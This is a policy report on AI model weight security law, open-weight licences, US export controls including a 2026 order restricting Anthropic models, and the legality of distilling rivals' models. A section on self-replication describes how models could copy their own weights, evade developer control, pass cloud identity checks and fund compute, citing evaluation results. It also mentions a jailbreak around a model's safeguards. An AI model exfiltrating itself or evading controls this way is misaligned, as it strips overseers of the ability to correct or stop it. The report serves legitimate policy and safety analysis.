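Under California's SB 53, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this covers internal and external parties, so the framework has to address dishonest employees as well as hackers. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the developer must also implement the framework. New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach. Illinois will do so from 2028, and Levi and colleagues describe its provision on weights as nearly identical.

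None of these laws specifies how secure the weights must be. A company that promises in its framework to have two people approve every transfer of weights would break that promise if only one person approved a transfer, but almost nothing would break a promise only to follow "industry practice". The yearly audit in Illinois will check a company's security only against the company's own framework.

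SB 1047 would have required developers to use reasonable protections appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled attackers, often working for governments, who may stay hidden in a network for months. A developer with a weak plan could have broken the law even if it followed the plan exactly. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, California's legislators included weight security in SB 53 but dropped the standard of reasonable, appropriate protection.

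The EU has a binding but general standard. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what this means for companies that sign it. According to Georgetown University's CSET, companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that signatories comply with the Act, which gives them more legal certainty and less paperwork than providers that prove compliance in other ways.

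The code is much more specific than the American laws. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a provider must keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights. The provider must prevent anyone from copying the weights to devices it doesn't manage, and protect them in storage and in transit. Only staff who need to enter its data centres may do so, and it must inspect the sites for unauthorised people and equipment. A provider can choose different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

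These duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one available for free. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, so a provider that relies on this exemption should compare the models on the relevant dangerous capabilities, not only on general benchmarks.

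### Which attackers must the defences stop?

A promise of "strong security" means little unless the developer specifies whom it expects to keep out. In 2024, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
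|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

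The levels describe a result, so a developer can change its methods as attacks change. But the levels are harder to verify than a list of measures. An auditor can check whether a register of copies exists, but has to estimate how the defences would work together to judge whether the company would withstand a year-long attack by a hundred professionals. The RAND researchers thought that reaching SL5 would take years and require help from national security agencies.

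The EU code requires each provider to name the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others the provider expects. A March 2025 draft set SL3 as the minimum, but the final code has no numerical minimum. It specifies many of the protective measures but leaves the provider some choice about how strong an attacker they must withstand.

When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders. It said explicitly that it was not aiming to stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically. Many critics would want a higher goal, but outsiders could at least see which attackers the security was meant to stop.

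The state laws don't require even this much detail. Legislators could require developers to name the kind of attacker their security is meant to stop, without setting a technical standard that would soon be outdated. A developer whose public framework stopped at SL2 would then have to explain why that level was enough.

### What open-weight licences allow

Security rules no longer prevent copying once a developer publishes its weights. The state laws protect only unreleased weights, and none of them forbids publication, though a large developer still has to consider the risks of release in its framework. Once the weights are published, the licence is the main rule on copying.

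Apache 2.0, a common software licence, gives users broad freedom. OpenAI chose it for its gpt-oss models. Meta used a more restrictive licence for Llama 4, a family of models it released in 2025. Both licences let people download, copy and modify the weights for free, but their conditions differ:

| Subject | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 Community License |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Allowed with a copy of the licence and the existing notices | Allowed with a copy of the licence and a prominent "Built with Llama" label |
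| Modification | Allowed, but changed files must carry a notice | Allowed, but the name of any distributed model made with Llama or its outputs must begin with "Llama" |
| Use | Any purpose | Must follow Meta's policy, which bans uses such as weapons development |
| Who may use it | Anyone | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission; the licence grants people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models |
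| End of the licence | Irrevocable, except that patent rights end if the user brings certain patent lawsuits | Meta may end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the weights |

A hospital could fine-tune either model on medical notes and keep the result private, because neither licence requires it to publish its changes. If it did publish the result, it could choose its own terms for its changes to the Apache-licensed model, but Meta's terms would still apply to the Llama version.

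In the EU, a developer that restricts who can use its model may have to do more paperwork than one that doesn't. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from producing some technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for this exemption if its licence restricts use above a certain number of users, as Meta's does.

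### What a licence can do after publication

A licence works best against a business that is easy to find and that a lawsuit could hurt. Meta could sue a large company that ignored the limit of 700 million users, or ask a website to remove a copy distributed without the required terms. The threat of a lawsuit also matters to companies that want to sell products or attract investors.

Meta's licence does little to stop an anonymous user. The prospect of breaching its use policy won't deter someone planning an attack. And someone who downloads the weights from an unofficial site may never have accepted the licence, so Meta might have to rely on copyright instead of contract. It is uncertain whether copyright covers weights, because American copyright protects human authorship and an automated training process sets the weights. Trade-secret law doesn't protect weights that the developer itself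 has published.

These remedies are limited, as Meta found in early 2023 after it offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but it could not remove the copies people already had.

Private licences carry a similar risk. In January 2024, Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. A developer can claim damages from such a customer under their contract, but can't make the weights secret again. Developers therefore need to check outside companies' security before giving them the weights.

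### The US export control that never took effect

The United States came closest to a direct rule against copying weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, created a category for model weights, 4E091. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) describes the rule as a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would refuse licences by default. An exception covered some transfers to companies from the United States and allied countries.

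King & Spalding explains that BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* could also cover weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on advanced chips made with US technology. In the rule, BIS also told cloud companies to watch for customers from certain countries who wanted to train models above the threshold on rented chips.

The rule exempted open-weight models. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a company in China, but could have posted them online without one, even though that company could then download them. This is because American export law mostly does not restrict published information.

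Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The control on weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months but had no practical effect. BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

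The November rule instead controls the chips that run AI models. BIS (2026) explained that companies had been able to get around chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

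That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. At the speed used earlier, these would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The two-terabyte model described above would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, with a few more needed for working space. The November rule can therefore slow a company that wants to train its own frontier model, but it would do little to stop one from running a stolen copy.

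### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Five months before BIS abolished the control on weights, the Commerce Department used other powers to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also offered Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

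The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". In the letter, quoted in News Times (2026), Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" for each export or transfer and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that could help people find flaws in software.

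Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in getting its product back, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release only days earlier.

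### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, raises doubts about Lutnick's use of export controls. The department had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify one. The military-intelligence rules concern particular countries, but the order also covered a Canadian using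 Fable for office work.

The most serious doubt is whether remote access counts as an export. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to Fable, the weights stay on a server that Anthropic controls and only the answer crosses the border. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked it.

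Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. A foreign intelligence service could also gain from using a model without holding its weights. But these are reasons to give the department the power by statute, with a procedure for the developer to see and answer the evidence. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe deployments on those terms.

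No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane.

### How the order ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited safeguards against "diversion risks" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for releases.

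On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, develop protocols with the government for future ones and tell officials about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. By 1 July, Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide, according to Bove (2026).

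The relaunched Fable was more limited than the original because new filters blocked more cybersecurity tasks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that at first the filters also caught some ordinary work, and Anthropic sent certain coding and debugging requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The order controlled access to the models, and there is no public evidence that anyone had copied their weights. It worked because Anthropic held the weights and could switch the models off in an evening. The same order would have done little if the developer had already published the weights. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, raised a related problem when he asked how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

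The legal dispute is likely to return. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November chip rule also appears to regulate a remote service without new authority from Congress. The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. If a court decides how far BIS can regulate rented computing power, its reasoning could also determine whether another order like the one in June would be upheld.

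### Red lines for models that copy themselves

A model could also copy its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks. Their statement proposed several "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

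The red line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. It also forbids the ability to copy, even if the model never uses it. This is a demanding rule because a model's ability to copy itself depends on its surroundings as well as its skills. Even a capable model needs access to its weights to copy them, and a fairly weak one may succeed if someone leaves the file accessible.

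In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and experts signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, released during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, and the organisers gave a ban on self-replication without human authorisation as an example. Governments had not reached such an agreement by the start of December 2026.

### Does any law forbid self-copying?

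The three state laws and the EU AI Act require developers to treat self-copying as a risk to manage or, in some cases, as an incident to report, but none of them bans it outright.

The state laws count a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk only if this could contribute to harm on the required scale, such as more than 50 deaths. In Illinois, a developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. SB 53 has the same requirement. A developer could meet this requirement by describing how it monitors its models, even if the models can copy themselves.

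The reporting duties have a large gap. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the unauthorized removal of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to a rented server and did nothing harmful there, the incident would not meet either definition. The developer might still have to report it under another clause if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

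MS Law Group lists unauthorised access to weights and loss of control among the incidents that must be reported in Illinois, and doesn't mention injury as a condition. But Illinois took most of its definitions from California, so the full list may require an injury, as California's does.

The EU addresses self-copying more directly. The AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" as a possible systemic risk, but it does so in a recital, which explains the law's purpose and creates no duty. Under the code of practice, providers must assess the risk of losing control of a model and may not proceed if they find the risk unacceptable. They must also protect against the model removing its own weights, for example by running it in an isolated environment.

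If a model removes its own weights in a serious security breach, a signatory has five days to send the European AI Office a first report, even if nobody has been hurt. California should adopt the same rule, because officials have the best chance of finding a stray copy before it causes harm.

### Can models copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success on its self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. The tests took place in controlled settings and measured separate parts of the process.

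An earlier paper from the institute, *RepliBench* (2025), describes the tests. The researchers wrote 86 tasks covering four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up a copy on another computer and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts. The models did worst at passing service providers' identity checks and at setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

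A model that scores 60 per cent on the parts of a task can have a lower chance of completing the whole. If it had to pass through four stages, with an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to about 75 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert the developer or teach the model what to avoid. The calculation only illustrates how much the model's chance of eventual success depends on whether anybody notices the first failure.

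In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, produced a running copy of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively when told to replicate. But the models ran on a computer that already held their weights, so they didn't have to get past a developer's security or find a new machine. The weights were also public, so anyone could have made the same copy by downloading them. The experiment is good evidence that models could carry out the copying step by 2024, but weak evidence that they could escape from a well-defended company.

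The tests measure what models can do when asked. The UK institute reported that it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Developers have since released much stronger models, so neither the 60 per cent figure nor the institute's assessment should replace new tests.

An escaped copy would also need chips to run on. The trillion-weight model would need about 32 H100s to run comfortably, which cost roughly $1,500 a day, and it would have to earn, steal or be given that money. A model with ten billion weights fits on one chip and costs about $50 a day, but it is much less capable. Cloud companies could therefore make escape harder by checking who rents their chips. Such checks were one of the obstacles that stopped models in the institute's tests. The November export rule expands these checks, but only to find customers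 from restricted countries.

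## Is it unlawful to train a model on another model's outputs?

No American statute specifically forbids a company from training its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Distillation usually breaks the contract under which the rival sells access, and it may also be computer fraud if the company gets the outputs through false accounts. The White House and a House committee want to act against Chinese companies that use distillation, but specialists disagree about how much harm it causes.

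### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. A company that wanted its student to write better software might proceed as follows:

1. It writes thousands of programming problems, or asks the teacher to write them.
2. It sends the problems to the teacher through a paid account and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running each program and keeping only those that work.
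4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of problems and answers.

In the last step, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of p, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 0.22 when p is 0.8. Training reduces this error, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

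During distillation, the teacher model's weights stay on its developer's servers. The student model has its own weights, often far fewer, and many different sets of weights could produce the same answers. In practice, nobody can recover a model's full set of weights from its ordinary text output. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip parts of training and says it cannot steal a whole model. The student still needs its own long first training run.

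Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Traditionally, the student model often learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible answer. A chatbot's customer normally sees only the text, which reveals less.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other ways distillers use the teacher model. They may ask it to write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data or grade the student model's own attempts. A student trained only on grades never receives an answer written by the teacher. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning because it makes good training material.

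Much distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Flash versions, and OpenAI sells a tool that lets customers distil its models into smaller ones. Disputes begin when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

### What the contracts forbid

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual customers own the answers they receive but may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement has a similar ban with two exceptions. A business may train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, as long as it doesn't distribute or sell the model. It may also use the answers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. A hospital could use ChatGPT's answers to train an internal model that sends letters to the right department, but it probably couldn't use them to build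 a general chatbot for sale.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or to help anyone else do so. Anthropic can approve exceptions, according to the full clause on ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets customers own its models' answers, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

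Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers "to develop models that compete with the Services" or to try to extract the weights. The first restriction doesn't cover models that don't compete with Google's.

These differences could matter in a dispute. Suppose a company used a chatbot to write product manuals in 2025 and trained a competing model on them in 2026. OpenAI's clause covers any such use of the output. Under Anthropic's clause, the company could argue that it had accessed Claude only to write manuals. OpenAI's terms also don't define "compete", so a customer with an unusual project may have to guess whether it needs permission.

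### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

According to CNAS, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column below divides his estimate among the companies in proportion to how many exchanges each had. These figures are rough, because some exchanges were probably much longer than others.

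| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship | 1 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 30 to 80 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | 120 to 310 billion |

The split weakens one of CNAS's arguments. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. CNAS argues that the tokens taken from Claude would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies. That is roughly true of MiniMax, whose share would be about 20 to 50 times as large, but DeepSeek's share would be smaller than the R1 dataset.

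Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

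Most of the accounts came through resellers who run large networks of them. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published the next day, includes no reply from the three companies, so it doesn't show whether they dispute the account. The White House has since said that it has its own information about Chinese campaigns, but Just Security notes that the public debate has so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies.

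### Which legal claims could succeed?

A distiller that signed up in its own name has breached its contract, which OpenAI can enforce without owning the model's outputs. OpenAI's business agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration but lets OpenAI ask a court to order an end to the abuse. The agreement generally caps damages at what the customer paid over the previous year, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

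Proving a loss is harder. OpenAI would have to show how much business it lost because a competitor trained a model on its answers, rather than because that competitor had good engineers. If a reseller opened the accounts, the Chinese developer may also never have accepted the terms, although a court might still hold it liable for inducing the reseller to break them.

Lambert writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that AI companies have largely not enforced these terms. Before the Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance in which a provider restricted a company's accounts.

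A copyright claim is likely to fail. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation doesn't copy the model's software code, and that American copyright protects an AI's output only if a human contributed enough to it. Even if an output did qualify, OpenAI's terms transfer any rights the company has in it to the customer, who here is the distiller.

A distiller could also argue fair use. The American developers use that defence for training on other people's copyrighted books and websites, so it would be awkward for them to reject it when a company trains on their models' answers.

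**Patent.** A patent protects an invention, such as a particular way of training a model. Collecting a model's answers doesn't by itself use the patented method. Sokhansanj adds that the frontier developers haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights and training methods can qualify, but its outputs are hard to call secret when anyone with an account can obtain them.

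The developers' best argument is that taking public information in bulk can reveal something no ordinary customer could learn. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could ask for a quote, but the defendant had allegedly gathered enough of the underlying database to threaten its owner's business.

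Sokhansanj thinks the Compulife case doesn't extend to distillation. Compulife's quotes came from a proprietary database, and the case also involved allegations of copied software code. A language model has no database of finished answers and generates each one on request.

Developers increasingly train models on text that their own models wrote. Toner suggests that if a distiller recreated that training data, a court could treat this as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) thinks that a model's capabilities taken together may count as a trade secret, but concedes that this would be a "novel interpretation".

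Much could depend on whether the distillers obtained Claude's hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj accepts that this would change the case, but writes that there is no evidence of it. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but did not say whether it succeeded. DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down. This produces a new explanation that may differ from the reasoning Claude used, so it is weaker evidence that anyone took a secret.

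**Computer fraud.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money didn't violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. For the same reason, a customer who breaks a provider's terms by training a competing model generally doesn't commit computer fraud.

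### What false accounts change

The result may differ when a distiller gets around a block. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another federal appeals court upheld convictions under the Act for taking protected records from a state website. The site was open to the public, but the defendants got past its identity check by entering other people's credentials.

Cuomo's facts don't match Anthropic's account exactly. The defendants saw records that they had no right to see, whereas a distiller with a false account receives the kind of answer that any customer could buy. But if Anthropic has banned a company or blocked its country, it can argue that the company had no right to any answers at all. The strength of the claim therefore depends on how the distiller got in:

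| Access | Main claim | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Account in its own name | Contract | Clear breach, but the loss is hard to prove |
| False account after a ban | Contract and computer fraud | Plausible, because the provider had withdrawn permission |
| Reseller that hides a blocked location | Computer fraud; contract against the reseller | Plausible, but it may be hard to prove what the developer knew |
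| Another customer's stolen credentials | Computer fraud | Strongest, and closest to *Cuomo* |
| Answers already posted on a public website | None obvious | Weak |

CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that handling the payments could be money laundering. The resellers may therefore be easier to prosecute than the companies that train on the answers.

Operators of services that resell access to AI models are still hard to catch. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models to people making non-consensual deepfake images. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS warns that such services often operate where enforcement is uneven and can reopen under new names.

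These claims concern how the distiller obtained the answers. Winning one wouldn't automatically make it unlawful to own or run the student model, and a company that later downloaded the student's published weights wouldn't have broken any contract with Anthropic.

### What the Model Theft Act and the White House memorandum would do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026. The Act targets foreign companies that distil American closed models without permission, but it doesn't make distillation a crime.

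Within 180 days of enactment, the government would have to assess which "entities of concern" (companies linked to countries such as China that the bill treats as security concerns) had carried out "model extraction attacks". It would also have to identify resellers who use fraudulent accounts to help users in those countries get around regional blocks. It would report to Congress 30 days later, update the assessment every year for three years and publish a list of the attackers.

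A committee of officials would then vote on adding each one to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their American assets and block transactions with them. Just Security defends that discretion because the president could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped.

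The original bill gave the assessment to the State Department. According to IAPS, an amendment moved it to the Commerce Department on 22 April, the day the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. The bill still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president. Just Security said it might be added to the annual defence authorisation bill. The assessment bill was still pending in July and faces the same January deadline as the other federal bills.

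A listed company might still be able to buy a model's answers lawfully, unless the president also blocked transactions with it or Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't count answers from a model on an American server as a controlled export. The same problem cast doubt on the June order against Anthropic's models.

The White House issued its own policy on 23 April in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. The memorandum creates no penalty, and it describes legitimate distillation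 as a vital part of making open models.

Neither document is aimed at American companies that distil one another's models. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied "Partly" and said AI companies generally do this. OpenAI could sue over such distillation, but the bill's sanctions wouldn't apply.

### The case for penalties

CNAS and IAPS argue that contracts and account bans can't deter a company that gains more from distillation than it risks. According to CNAS, one large Chinese reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. If companies treat closed accounts this way, only a government can impose penalties large enough to deter them.

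They also see distillation as a way around American export controls on chips. A Chinese developer that uses Claude to generate its training data is using computing power in American data centres, which frees its own scarce chips for other work. Other Chinese companies can then distil the resulting model, especially if its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese military may also benefit, since IAPS cites evidence that it wants to use DeepSeek's models.

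CNAS accepts that nobody has measured this benefit directly, but infers that it is large because skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market went to such trouble to get the answers. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies must give up their "reliance on shortcuts". The inference is reasonable, but companies also spend money on methods that help only slightly, particularly when those methods are cheap.

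CNAS wants the president to first block transactions with resellers involved in documented campaigns and bar American companies from selling AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued, he could freeze their assets too.

IAPS also suggests using a 2022 law on trade-secret theft that requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreign companies that meet its conditions. Courts might not accept that distillation is trade-secret theft, so IAPS proposes amending the Model Theft Act to treat every company identified under the act as connected to such theft.

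### The case for restraint

Sokhansanj opposes having Congress define distillation as trade-secret theft to punish Chinese companies, because American developers might later use the same definition in private lawsuits against smaller competitors. That would give those developers something close to a property right in text that copyright law doesn't protect. The companies with the best models would benefit most, even though they trained those models on other people's books, research and software.

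Critics of Anthropic made a similar point in February. Lichtenberg recalls that the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens the claim that a company should control every later use of its model's outputs, though it doesn't excuse using fraudulent accounts.

Lambert worries most about researchers. In Interconnects, he describes a team that uses a GPT model to create examples for a small program that converts PDF files into text. The team runs the program on a huge number of documents and trains a new model on the resulting text. He asks whether the new model was distilled from GPT. A university lawyer who couldn't answer might tell the team to stop.

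Rules against models built on distilled data could also affect many other models. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on data from Chinese open-weight models, and Lambert's institute used both open and closed models to train its Olmo series. If sanctions made Chinese open-weight models too risky to use, Lambert thinks American researchers would need at least six months to build replacements. He expects the Chinese companies to keep distilling despite the sanctions.

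He also cites an argument by the investor and writer Kevin Xu that distillation may keep Chinese developers dependent on American ones. A company that always copies the leader may never learn how to overtake it. If so, stopping distillation would widen the American lead now but could produce stronger competitors later. The argument is speculative, and it does little to address concerns about what a Chinese model could do next year.

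Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the Model Theft Act but wants Congress to narrow it. The bill's definition of an attack relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which vary between providers and change often. She would limit the definition to cases that involve both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract the model's capabilities. She also wants a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

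Her definition is better than the bill's. A private company shouldn't be able to widen the scope of federal sanctions by editing its website, and her definition would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

Both sides agree on several defensive measures. CNAS, IAPS and Sokhansanj all want developers to share information about suspicious accounts, and all see competition law as a possible obstacle. Sharing matters because a distiller can spread its requests across Anthropic, OpenAI and several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small part of the campaign. But the companies are competitors, and their lawyers are cautious about what they may share. Clearer government guidance would help without restricting anyone's research.

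### The measurement that would decide

The main factual dispute is how much a student model improves by training on the answers it took. DeepSeek's case shows why this is hard for outsiders to judge. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies, yet Sokhansanj counts its models among China's most powerful. That suggests a developer can do well without much distillation from Claude, but DeepSeek may also have used other American models or run campaigns that nobody detected.

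Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to concentrate on useful skills.

The direct test is to train the same model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled answers and once without. CNAS describes this experiment but thinks outsiders can't run it on a real Chinese model. They would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the answers it collected, and full-size training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

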